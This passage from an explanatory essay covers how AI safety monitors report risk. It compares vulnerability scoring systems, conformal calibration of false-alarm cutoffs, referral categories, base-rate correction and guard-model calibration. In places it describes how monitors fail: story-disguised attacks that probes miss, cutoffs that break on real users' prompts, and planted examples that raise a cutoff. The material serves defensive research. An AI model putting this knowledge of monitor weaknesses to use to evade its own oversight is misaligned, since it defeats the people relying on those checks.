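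The three systems do agree on Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that lets attackers run their own code. Exploit Intel's *High EPSS Vulnerabilities with Public Exploits* lists it with a CVSS score of 10.0 and an SSVC exploitation status of "active". Its EPSS score in February 2024 was 0.976, higher than 99.998% of all others, according to Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied*. But as Jacobs points out in *EPSS vs Log4Shell*, nobody needed a scoring system to know that Log4Shell was urgent.

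SSVC also gives different users different answers. In a pilot study of CVE-2017-5638, a flaw in the web software Apache Struts, it recommended "immediate" for the supplier and "out-of-cycle" for an organisation using the software. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* advises adapting the decision process but keeping the questions and possible answers unchanged. Organisations can then exchange answers such as "exploitation: active" and apply their own rules. This deals with much of the problem of different cutoffs, but only because users share the evidence behind the label. The final label alone would be as hard to adapt as the vendor's "medium".

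### Decimals that promise too much

CVSS rates flaws to one decimal place, but Spring and colleagues point out that its designers aimed for an accuracy of only ±0.5, and that errors in practice are around ±1.5 to 2.5. An error of ±1.5 is enough to cover the whole "medium" range. They conclude that the decimals order flaws within a category essentially at random, so a flaw rated 4.6 is not reliably worse than one rated 4.5. In SSVC, by contrast, three patches labelled "scheduled" have equal priority, and the organisation can install them in whichever order is most convenient.

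People seem to trust the scores too much. Official guidance for CVSS advises against setting priorities by the basic severity score alone, yet Spring and colleagues report that the US government and the payment card industry both require prioritising that way. This is evidence that organisations misuse severity scores, but it doesn't show that they would treat a label more carefully.

Turning a noisy number into a label doesn't remove the noise. By Spring and colleagues' calculation, a CVSS score of 8.9 is "60% high and 40% critical". The label "high" hides this, and a reader can no longer distinguish an 8.9 from a 7.5 that is clearly high. Reporting 8.9 with its margin of error would correct the false precision and keep the information. SSVC avoids this problem because its analysts choose among descriptions and never calculate a score, but different analysts can still choose different descriptions.

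### Rules that outsiders can check

When an organisation fixes its categories in advance, an auditor can check whether it followed its own rule. SSVC makes this easy because a decision tree fits in a table of roughly 30 to 100 rows, each listing one combination of answers and the resulting action. Analysts can also record the evidence for every answer. To downgrade an inconvenient case, an organisation would have to change an answer or a row, and either change would leave a trace. EPSS is harder to inspect. CERT/CC complained in 2022 that only a handful of people had access to EPSS's code and data.

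An audit is less useful if two honest analysts reach different answers. In the pilot of SSVC's first version, six analysts rated nine vulnerabilities using identical information. Spring and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.81 for the state of exploitation but 0.12 for the impact on safety. For the recommended action, it was 0.23 when the analysts acted as suppliers of the software and 0.30 when they acted as users. Five of the six had helped to write the system, which probably raised the agreement. Spring and colleagues later rewrote several definitions but did not repeat the test. CVSS ratings are also inconsistent. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 professionals whose ratings differed from one another's and from their own earlier ones.

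A developer could also fix a rule in advance using probabilities, such as stopping every conversation with a probability above 5%. Once the outcomes are known, an auditor can check whether the probabilities were calibrated. The auditor can't check "out-of-cycle" this way, because it is an instruction rather than a prediction.

### How the systems compare in practice

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied all three systems, and a fourth called the Exploitability Index, to 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Only five vulnerabilities appeared in the top 100 of all four. Some disagreement is natural because severity, likelihood and urgency are different things, but a team that switched systems would fix different flaws first.

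Neither SSVC's labels nor CVSS's decimal scores reliably produced a short list. CVSS has about 100 possible scores, yet so many vulnerabilities tied that its top 20 contained 198. SSVC's results depended on how important the affected software was to the organisation. At medium importance, its three most urgent labels covered 8, 13 and 37 vulnerabilities, which a security team could handle, but at high importance, ties expanded the top 20 to 279.

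Thirteen of the 600 vulnerabilities were in the US government's catalogue of those that attackers have exploited. CVSS scored 12 of the 13 above 7, but it also scored more than half of all the vulnerabilities that high. SSVC gave its top label to all 13 at high importance, to 8 at medium and to none at low. SSVC's result can't count as successful prediction, because the researchers used the same catalogue to decide whether exploitation was "active".

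EPSS appears to do worst, but its record doesn't show that its probabilities were wrong. Koscinski and colleagues looked up its past scores for all 1,226 vulnerabilities then in the catalogue. Only 19.9% had scored 0.5 or higher in any monthly reading before they were listed, and 22.4% had no score at all. The missing scores are a weakness for a team that has to act early. The rarity of high scores, however, is compatible with good calibration. If each of 10,000 vulnerabilities has a 2% chance of exploitation, attackers will exploit about 200 of them, and a perfectly calibrated system will have scored all 200 at 0.02. To test calibration, the researchers would also have needed scores for vulnerabilities that attackers never exploited.

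Hellsten and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a commercial system on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015, and again found strong disagreement. Because EPSS reports a probability, they could extend its forecast from 30 days to a year:

$$p_{365} = 1 - (1 - p_{30})^{365/30}$$

A 1% chance over 30 days becomes about 11.5% over a year if the monthly risk stays constant, but no comparable calculation can convert "scheduled" or "medium" to a longer period.

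One proposal is to combine the systems into a composite score, but Koscinski and colleagues warn that averaging scores with different meanings may only amplify the noise. CERT/CC's more promising proposal is to use a high EPSS score as evidence when answering SSVC's question about exploitation, if the organisation's network resembles those in EPSS's training data. The probability then informs the decision, and the person who has to act still sees a category.

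### A middle category for doubtful cases

Any cutoff treats nearly identical cases differently. If a monitor stops conversations that score 10% or higher, it stops one at 10.1% and passes one at 9.9%, even though the diagnostic can't reliably distinguish them. Advocates of categories reply that a middle category can mean "examine further". This creates two boundaries instead of one, but a small error at either matters less, because a harmless conversation just above the lower boundary or a harmful one just below the upper boundary gets a second look.

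The Gemini researchers built a monitor that sorts prompts into three categories. A probe scores every prompt using activations that the model has already computed. Prompts below a lower cutoff pass, those above an upper cutoff trigger an alarm, and a language model judges the rest. The developer can set both cutoffs by trying many pairs on labelled prompts, without turning the score into a probability. Formal rules for referring uncertain cases exist, but this system needs only labelled examples and a decision about how much each kind of error matters.

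The researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, partly because attacks are rare. On this measure, the selected probe had an error of 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper language models, had an error of 2.04%. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. A combination of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, and passing 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either alone. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the accuracy gain. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work with Gemini.

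Past a certain point, passing more prompts to the language model raised the error, presumably because it overrode the probe on cases the probe had right. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of cost.

The middle category helps only with harmful cases that score in the middle. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise attacks as part of a story, and the selected probe, using a single cutoff, missed 42% of them. A lower boundary would send some of these for a second check, but any the probe scored near zero would still pass. Even when Flash examined every disguised attack, it missed 21%.

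## The case for categories with a stated error rate

An overseer who sees only the label "stop" doesn't know how often the monitor stops harmless conversations. An intermediate option is to report the category with an error rate for the rule that assigned it, such as "flagged by a rule that flags at most 5% of safe cases".

The 5% is the share of safe conversations that the rule flags. It doesn't mean that a flagged conversation has a 95% chance of being harmful, since that chance also depends on the detection rate and the base rate. The 5% figure is easier to establish than a probability because the developer needs only a sample of safe cases, which are usually plentiful.

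### Fixing the false-alarm rate

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed this approach for hypothesis testing in the 1930s. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) applies it to classifiers. The user chooses the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, $\alpha$, and looks for the rule that misses the fewest unsafe cases within that limit:

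$$\text{minimise } P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsafe}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{flag} \mid \text{safe}) \le \alpha$$

Neyman and Pearson proved which rule catches the most unsafe cases within a limit on false alarms. The rule ranks cases by how many times more likely their evidence is among unsafe cases than among safe ones, then flags cases from the top until it reaches the limit. Any score that puts cases in the same order gives the same rule, so the score must rank cases well but doesn't need to be calibrated.

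The user doesn't have to say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, although choosing a 5% false alarm rate over 1% is still a judgement about that trade-off. They don't need to know the base rate either, because the rule flags the same share of safe conversations even if attacks become ten times as common.

*Imbalanced classification* (2020) points out that if a developer sets the cutoff so that the rule flags 5% of the safe cases in a test set, the true false-alarm rate has a considerable chance of exceeding 5%, because the test set is only a sample.

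### Setting a cutoff with 200 safe examples

Split conformal calibration corrects for the size of the sample. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version that needs only safe examples. With 200 of them and a 5% target, the developer proceeds as follows:

1. Finish training the diagnostic and make no further changes to it.
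2. Collect 200 safe cases that played no part in the training, from the setting where the diagnostic will run.
3. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Multiply $n+1$ by $1-\alpha$ and round up. Here 201 × 0.95 is 190.95, which rounds up to 191.
5. Use the 191st smallest score as the cutoff, and flag every new case that scores above it.

If a new safe case comes from the same source as the 200 safe cases, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 201. It exceeds the cutoff only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/201, or just under 5%. Ties between scores can only lower that chance, and the argument holds however bad the diagnostic is.

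However, 10/201 is the average false-alarm rate over all the samples of 200 that the developer might have drawn. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn that an "unlucky" sample can lead to a higher rate. If there are no ties, the true rate for a particular sample follows a Beta(10, 191) distribution, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. It has a 45% chance of being above 5% and a 6% chance of being above 7.5%.

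A developer who wants more certainty can choose a higher cutoff. If the cutoff is the 196th smallest score, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% falls below 3%. The rule then flags an average of 2.5% of safe cases, but it detects fewer unsafe ones.

### Small error rates need many examples

A service with a million harmless conversations a day would flag 50,000 of them at a 5% false-alarm rate, so its developer might want 0.1% instead. A 0.1% rate requires at least 999 safe examples. With 998, step 4 gives 999 × 0.999 = 998.001, which rounds up to 999, but there is no 999th score to use.

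Even 999 examples are barely enough, because the cutoff is then the highest score among them. One harmful conversation mislabelled as safe could raise the cutoff above the scores of most attacks. If every label is correct, the true false-alarm rate still has a 14% chance of being more than twice the target.

| Target false-alarm rate | Safe examples needed to meet it on average | Needed to be 95% sure of meeting it | Needed for a typical error of about a third of the target |
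|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 199 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 999 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 9,999 |

The first two sample-size columns give the smallest samples that work, with the highest safe score as the cutoff. The last column follows from Bates and colleagues' result that the relative spread depends on the sample size multiplied by the target, so a target one-fiftieth as large needs fifty times as many examples for the same relative precision.

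### Several categories with their own limits

One calibration sample can support several categories. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, did this for a filter that looks for phishing and spam. They compare each new email's score with the scores of $n$ legitimate emails and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of legitimate emails scoring at least as high}}{n+1}$$

This $p$ measures how unusual the score would be for a legitimate email, not the probability that the email is phishing. The filter delivers emails with $p$ above 0.10, sends those between 0.01 and 0.10 to an analyst and those between 0.005 and 0.01 to a specialist, and blocks the rest. On average, at most 10% of legitimate emails therefore reach an analyst or a stricter category, at most 1% reach a specialist or are blocked, and at most 0.5% are blocked.

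One study calibrated three classifiers on 2,000 legitimate emails and compared the results with cutoffs chosen in the usual way on a separate validation set. The target false-alarm rate was 1%.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary cutoff | False alarms, conformal cutoff | Detected, ordinary cutoff | Detected, conformal cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
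| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The two prompted language models, both fairly old, gave only 11 and 10 different scores, so a cutoff could fall in only a few places. Platt-style rescaling and isotonic regression did not move their cutoffs, since neither method can separate emails with the same score. Moving GPT-4o's cutoff by one step took the false-alarm rate from above the target to far below it and lost a third of the detections. Bista and colleagues would reject GPT-4o for this use. Averaging three of its answers produced 105 different scores and raised detection to 73.2% at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Conformal calibration found a cutoff that met the target, but that cutoff could be useful only with a finer score.

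### Referring uncertain cases

The filter sends doubtful emails to an analyst. In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when referral is worth its cost, assuming that the probabilities are known. Let either kind of mistake cost 1 and a referral cost $c$. If a case is unsafe with probability $p$, passing it costs $p$ on average and stopping it costs $1-p$. Referral is cheapest when $c$ is less than both, which gives the form of Chow's rule in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020):

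$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{stop} & \text{if } p > 1-c \\ \text{refer} & \text{if } c \le p \le 1-c \\ \text{pass} & \text{if } p < c \end{cases}$$

If a referral carries a loss of 0.2, the overseer refers cases with probabilities between 20% and 80%. As with a single cutoff, the decision depends only on which side of each boundary the probability falls.

The same reasoning works with unequal losses. If a miss has a loss of 99, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.1, review has the lowest expected loss for any case with a probability between about 0.1% and 90%, provided the reviewer is always right. The "review" category would then cover nearly the whole scale. Chow's rule also depends on accurate probabilities at its boundaries. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimates contain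 errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class.

*CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested referral on records from emergency departments, where staff give each arriving patient one of five urgency levels. Its model predicts the level from vital signs and the patient's stated complaint, and computes a confidence score that accounts for missing information and disagreement between the two sources. When the model decided every case, it rated 9.6% of patients as less urgent than they were. When it referred the 20% of cases with the lowest confidence, the rate among the remaining patients fell to 4.7%, which means the referred cases contained about 60% of these mistakes. In a second dataset, the rate fell from 11.2% to 5.3%.

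These measured results do not set a formal limit on the error rate for future patients. The benefit also depends on how well staff assess the deferred cases.

Some referral is unavoidable when a diagnostic makes more mistakes than the overseer will accept. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. If the diagnostic is wrong on a share $\mu$ of cases and the overseer accepts a share $\alpha$ among those it decides, it must refer at least

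$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of them. This is the best case, in which the diagnostic would have got every referred case wrong. With an error rate of 24% and a target of 10%, it must refer at least 15.6%.

Referral also lets a diagnostic limit both false alarms and misses. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) use labelled examples of both classes to choose two cutoffs, and leave the cases between them undecided. In one simulation, the two classes had bell-shaped scores with averages two standard deviations apart. Limiting both error rates to 10% of the decided cases left 42% undecided, compared with 19% for an ideal rule that knew the true distributions. When the averages were three standard deviations apart, the method left only 1.7% undecided. A diagnostic that separates the classes poorly would refer most cases to reviewers.

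### Limits on other kinds of error

Misses can differ greatly in seriousness. Conformal risk control can limit the average of any bounded loss, as long as the loss never rises when the rule becomes stricter. Reviewers could, for example, rate the harm in each conversation from 0 to 1 and count that rating as the loss if the monitor lets the conversation pass. Let $\lambda$ measure how strict the monitor is, $\hat R(\lambda)$ be its average loss on $n$ calibration cases, and $B$ be the largest possible loss. Angelopoulos and Bates give the rule: choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which

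$$\hat R(\lambda) \le \alpha - \frac{B-\alpha}{n}$$

With 1,000 cases, a maximum loss of 1 and a target of 10%, the average loss on the sample must be at most 9.91%. A target of 0.1% again needs at least 999 cases.

The developer has to choose the calibration cases carefully. If 1% of conversations are harmful, a monitor that passes every conversation has an average loss of at most 1%. To limit the share of harmful conversations that get through, the developer must calibrate on harmful conversations alone, and 999 of those are much harder to find than 999 conversations of any kind.

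Other error rates can rise as well as fall when the rule becomes stricter. One is the share of stopped conversations that were harmless, since a higher cutoff removes both correct and mistaken stops. Learn-then-Test can handle these error rates. In Kotte's version, the developer starts with the strictest cutoff, calculates an upper confidence limit for its error rate, and moves on to the next cutoff if the limit is within the target. The developer continues until a cutoff fails, then keeps the last one that passed. The true error rate is then within the target with a chosen confidence, such as 90%.

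The user also needs to know which cases the error rate covers. If a monitor decides 10% of cases and gets half of them wrong, its error rate is 5% across all cases but 50% among the cases it decides. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues for limiting the error rate among the cases a model answers, which here is the 50% figure.

Researchers have begun to use these methods for language-model safety. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses conformal risk control to limit measures such as the rate of safety violations, without access to the models' internals. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) looks for new kinds of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Its detector compares each prompt with examples from every known source. The researchers choose the lowest cutoff that keeps alarms within two limits, one for streams of prompts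 from a single known source and one for streams that switch between known sources. They set both limits without data from the new source, so the limits apply only to false alarms, and the detection rate has to be measured separately.

### What the error rate leaves out

A rule that flags 5% of conversations at random has a 5% false-alarm rate but misses 95% of attacks. When Angelopoulos and Bates calibrated a filter for toxic comments to a 10% false-alarm rate, it caught 70% of them, but they had to measure that separately. If attackers then learned to disguise their comments, detection could fall sharply while the false-alarm rate stayed at 10%. An overseer therefore also needs a detection rate, measured on attacks like those the monitor will face.

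The false-alarm rate is also an average over safe cases. If 5% of harmless conversations come from security researchers, a monitor could flag all of those and no other harmless conversations, and still meet a 5% target.

Finally, the calculation assumes that future safe cases resemble the calibration sample. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond AUROC* that cutoffs set on 200 curated prompts often exceeded their false-alarm limits on real users' prompts. The failure was smaller when Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, where the false-alarm rate was 2.1%, twice the target.

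A large sample can also contain less information than its size suggests if the examples are not independent. *PathoSafe*, a study of pathogen detection, examined a guarantee that treated cells from the same microscope slide as independent examples, and found that it held in only 20% of the data splits. A monitor could have the same problem with a thousand conversations from ten users.

### Separate cutoffs, weights and fresh examples

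Defenders of stated error rates have answers to these problems with averages and changing data. To address unequal treatment, the developer can calibrate a separate cutoff for each group, so that the 5% limit applies to security researchers as well as to everyone else. The monitor must then identify which group a conversation belongs to, and each group needs its own sample. If the groups were twenty topics, a 0.1% target for each would require almost 20,000 safe examples in total. Angelopoulos and Bates note that a guarantee for every possible kind of case is impossible in general.

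If the mix of conversations changes, the developer can give more weight to calibration examples of the kinds that have become more common. This works if the developer knows how the mix has changed and each kind of conversation still gets the same range of scores. It doesn't help with kinds of conversation that are missing from the calibration sample.

One medical study shows how much error can remain. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested conformal methods that report a set of possible subtypes for a pancreatic tumour. The set should have included the true subtype 95% of the time. On patients from a new source, it did so 84.7% of the time when each class was calibrated separately, and adding weights did not change that figure.

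In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, the corresponding figure fell from 90.4% to 84.2% on images from another dataset, below the 90% target. However, the system also accepted its own diagnosis less often, in 11.5% of cases instead of 32%. In this case, the rise in referrals could have warned users that the data had changed.

The third reply is to keep recalibrating. Kotte tested a method that adjusts the cutoff after each result, on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. When the data changed gradually, the method reduced violations of the error target from 60% to 4%. When the data switched abruptly to a dataset on which the model's error rate exceeded the target, it failed in 14 of 16 cases, as many as a fixed cutoff. A separate check correctly approved none of the 16, but it received the correct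 answer for every item, including those the system had withheld, and few live monitors could get that much feedback.

Recalibration can introduce errors. Bista and colleagues warn that emails confirmed as legitimate aren't a random sample, because some count as legitimate only after the filter has cleared them. If a developer recalibrated a monitor using only the conversations it had passed, every score in the new sample would lie below the old cutoff, so each round would lower the cutoff and flag more harmless conversations. To avoid this, reviewers have to check flagged conversations too and add the harmless ones to the sample. They also have to keep attackers from planting examples in the sample, since harmless messages written to score highly would raise the cutoff and let more attacks through.

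## Whether probe and detector scores are calibrated

Whether a diagnostic reports categories or numbers, someone has to check its output against labelled cases, which are usually clearer than real conversations and far more often harmful. For example, McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to spot high-stakes conversations, and plotted calibration curves as well as measuring detection.

### Probes tested on clear-cut cases

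McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write about 8,000 training messages. The model first produced pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then messages that someone in each situation might write. It also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in the rating. The researchers discarded every message with a stakes rating between 4 and 7 or a confidence below 8.

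The test data came from six existing datasets, including medical notes and posts about mental health. These were labelled and filtered in the same way, then balanced so that half the cases were high-stakes. The calibration curves therefore describe only clear cases in a balanced sample, whereas a live monitor would also have to score ambiguous conversations like those the filter removed.

On the test sets, the best probes ranked conversations well, with an average AUROC above 0.91. Their calibration curves lay mostly above the diagonal, so more conversations were high-stakes (by GPT-4o's labels) than the scores implied. Calibration was worst on the mental health posts and a set of medical dialogues, though the curve for the dialogues is unreliable because there were only 86 of them. The probes also ranked the mental health posts poorly, and the researchers suggest that the probes never properly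 learned what "high-stakes" means there. Most of the language models the researchers tried as monitors were also poorly calibrated.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe had a detection rate of only 43% and the best language model only 55%, so the researchers conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They suggest using a probe as a first filter instead, with a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40%.

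Because the probes were imperfectly calibrated, McKenzie and colleagues' two-stage system sends a language model the cases nearest the median score instead of those near 0.5. This makes sense on a balanced test set, where the median falls roughly where the two classes meet. But if one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, the median conversation is an ordinary one, and the rule would send the language model cases that are almost certainly harmless. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend the median rule for deployment either, but for a different reason, which is that a real system would use the high-stakes label itself to trigger further checks.

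Adding 32 labelled examples from the new setting, half of them high-stakes, noticeably improved the probes' ranking. But where one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, reviewers would have to read about 16,000 random conversations to find 16 high-stakes examples.

### What 99% means when harm is rare

Balanced training data is common even among developers who expect almost no harmful traffic. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues describe probes they trained at Anthropic to detect requests for help with biological weapons. The roughly 70,000 training prompts were evenly split between harmful and harmless, but when the researchers estimated running costs, they assumed that harmful prompts make up a negligible share of real traffic.

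Suppose that a probe is perfectly calibrated on balanced data and gives a conversation a 99% chance of being harmful. On that data, harmful conversations get this score 99 times as often as harmless ones. Now put the probe in a service where one conversation in a thousand is harmful, so that there are 999 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Elkan's correction multiplies the two ratios:

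$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{99}{1} \times \frac{1}{999} \approx 0.099, \qquad p' \approx 9\%$$

About ten of every eleven conversations with this score are harmless. The same calculation for other scores and base rates gives:

| Probability on balanced data | 10% of cases harmful | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 91.7% | 50% | 9.0% |
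| 99.9% | 99.1% | 91.0% | 50% |

Correcting a probe's score for a low base rate magnifies small errors at the top of the scale. If a probe reports 99.9% on balanced data when the true figure is 99%, the error is less than one percentage point and would barely show on a calibration curve. But after correction for a base rate of 0.1%, the overseer sees 50% when the true probability is 9%. To detect the error in advance, an evaluator would need hundreds of labelled cases with scores in that narrow range.

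Ignoring the base rate can reverse the direction of an error. McKenzie and colleagues' probes gave scores that were mostly too low for a balanced test set. In a service where high-stakes conversations are rare, the same scores would be much too high if read as probabilities.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of small, fast classifiers, expresses the same correction as a shift in the logarithm of the odds. It also cites a finding by Li and Yang that 50 labelled examples from the new setting can restore most of the lost calibration. That result is encouraging for a spam filter, but if only one conversation in a thousand is harmful, 50 random examples will probably contain no harmful ones.

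A cutoff on the raw score keeps its detection and false-alarm rates without this correction. Cunningham and colleagues compare probes by how much harm each detects at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, without converting scores to probabilities. In their two-stage system, a classifier that uses little compute clears every prompt scoring below a cutoff and passes the rest to a large model. This cut the compute needed for monitoring more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy, though they did not test it against attackers trying to fool the first-stage classifier.

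### Overconfidence in guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Its score comes from the probabilities it assigns to the two verdicts. Researchers usually test whether this score matches how often the verdict is right. If it does, a "safe" verdict with 90% confidence implies a 10% chance of harm.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. The average calibration error was 14.4 percentage points for WildGuard, the best guard for prompts, and 11.4 for MD-Judge, the best for answers. In one comparison, three of four guards made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified.

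On prompts designed to get around safeguards, WildGuard had the best F1 score in the test, 92.8%, but a calibration error of 34.9 points. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct.) An F1 score that high means that at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can explain no more than about 13 of the 34.9 points. The rest must come from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave with too little confidence, which Liu and colleagues don't discuss. A developer who assumed that WildGuard was always overconfident, and lowered its confidence in every verdict, would have made the calibration of those correct verdicts worse.

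More recently, *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) still found overconfidence in all six general-purpose language models it tested on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks. It also tested four dedicated guards on six of the benchmarks. On those that didn't overlap with the guards' training data, the guards had an average calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models.

Hu removed most of this error with a simple correction called temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a single fitted number. For the most overconfident model that number was 9, which turns a stated confidence of 99.9% into 68%. The correction reduced calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6. It didn't change the ranking or any verdict, so an overseer who saw only "flag" or "don't flag" would have noticed no difference. Hu fitted the correction on one half of a collection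 and tested it on the other half, so the improvement may not carry over to new traffic.

Hu also asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For every model, these coarse ratings were better calibrated than the probabilities behind the verdicts. Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error was 0.086 with the ratings and 0.195 with the probabilities. But the probabilities were better at ranking the verdicts by how likely they were to be wrong, and developers need that ranking to choose cases for human review.

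In *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was the best on average at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, but it was less well calibrated than LLaDA-Guard, a guard the researchers built themselves. Qwen3Guard's calibration error was 0.138, compared with 0.088 for LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard hides words in a text and measures how well it can restore them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. To turn this comparison into a probability, the researchers assume that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so a service where harm is rare would still have to apply the base-rate correction.

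They also counted the wrong verdicts given with confidence above 90%, and Qwen3Guard again did substantially worse. Such mistakes matter for categories as well as probabilities, because a harmful text that a guard labels safe with high confidence will usually be left out of a "review" category too.

Calibration also differs between families of guards. According to *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a form of robustness training reduced the calibration error of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%, but Llama Guard 3 still had an error of 0.23 to 0.29 on one benchmark, depending on model size and training version. IBM's Granite Guardian models were relatively well calibrated before this training. A developer who replaces one guard with another can't assume the old correction still applies.

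The best calibration figures come from a monitor trained to be calibrated. *ProbGuard* (2026) samples many continuations of the same text and labels each one safe or unsafe, which gives the monitor a frequency to train against instead of the single outcome of a real conversation. On one dataset, the monitor's calibration error was between 0.007 and 0.028 for three language models, although it was trained on only one of them. The monitor reads the models' output probabilities. A probe trained on that one model's internal activations didn't transfer to the other two.

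### How the average hides missed attacks

A low calibration error is poor evidence that a monitor catches attacks. Of the five models Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall calibration error, 0.127, but it missed 54% of harmful items. Its error was 0.063 on harmless items and 0.310 on harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, with an error of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, and it flagged 85% of the harmless items.

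Half of Hu's items were harmful. The rarer attacks are, the less they affect the average. Suppose that an evaluator measures the calibration error on $N$ cases, and that a group of $n_k$ cases with scores near zero contains one missed attack. The attack raises the observed frequency of harm in the group by $1/n_k$. The group has a weight of $n_k/N$ in the average, so the attack can add at most

$$\frac{n_k}{N} \times \frac{1}{n_k} = \frac{1}{N}$$

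to the calibration error, and $m$ missed attacks can add at most $m/N$. In a sample of 100,000 conversations with 100 attacks, a detector that gave every conversation a score of zero would miss every attack and have a calibration error of 0.001.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports that one detector's calibration error was 0.062 on attacks and harmless cases together, but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The correct score for every attack is 1, so the attacks' average score was only about 0.09.

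A high attack-only figure shows that the detector can't pick out the attacks, but the figure doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense. If 0.1% of conversations are attacks, a detector that gives every conversation a probability of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated, yet its error on the attacks alone is 0.999. An overseer could learn much the same from the detection rate, if the developer reports it for each kind of attack.

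Tiny errors in low probabilities can still matter. By the cutoff formula, the difference between 0% and 0.1% changes the decision only if a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm, but a developer worried about mass-casualty weapons might well think a miss is that much worse.

### Cutoffs that fail on real users' prompts

A developer who reports only categories avoids overconfident probabilities but still has to choose a cutoff. Tehabsim and colleagues tested how well cutoffs transfer from curated data to real use, for four detectors that use a model's internal signals and a simpler one that measures how improbable a prompt's wording is. They set each cutoff to flag 5% of 200 curated instructions, then counted false alarms on 500 prompts from real users.

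| False alarms on real users' prompts (target 5%) | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK (compares activations with stored examples) | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe (compares gradients) | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect (reads hidden states) | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Improbable wording | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

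With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, but most of the observed rates are higher. On a second collection of real prompts, the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations. The small calibration sample doesn't explain the failure, because setting MTK's cutoff on an equally small sample of real prompts produced fewer false alarms than setting it on curated prompts.

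The cutoff was too low because the curated instructions got lower scores than real prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues point out that, for MTK and the linear probe, the same curated collection also supplied some of the harmless examples used to build the detector. A label stating "at most 5% of safe prompts flagged" would have been wrong by a factor of two to five for MTK. A probability fitted to the same curated prompts would have been wrong for the same reason.

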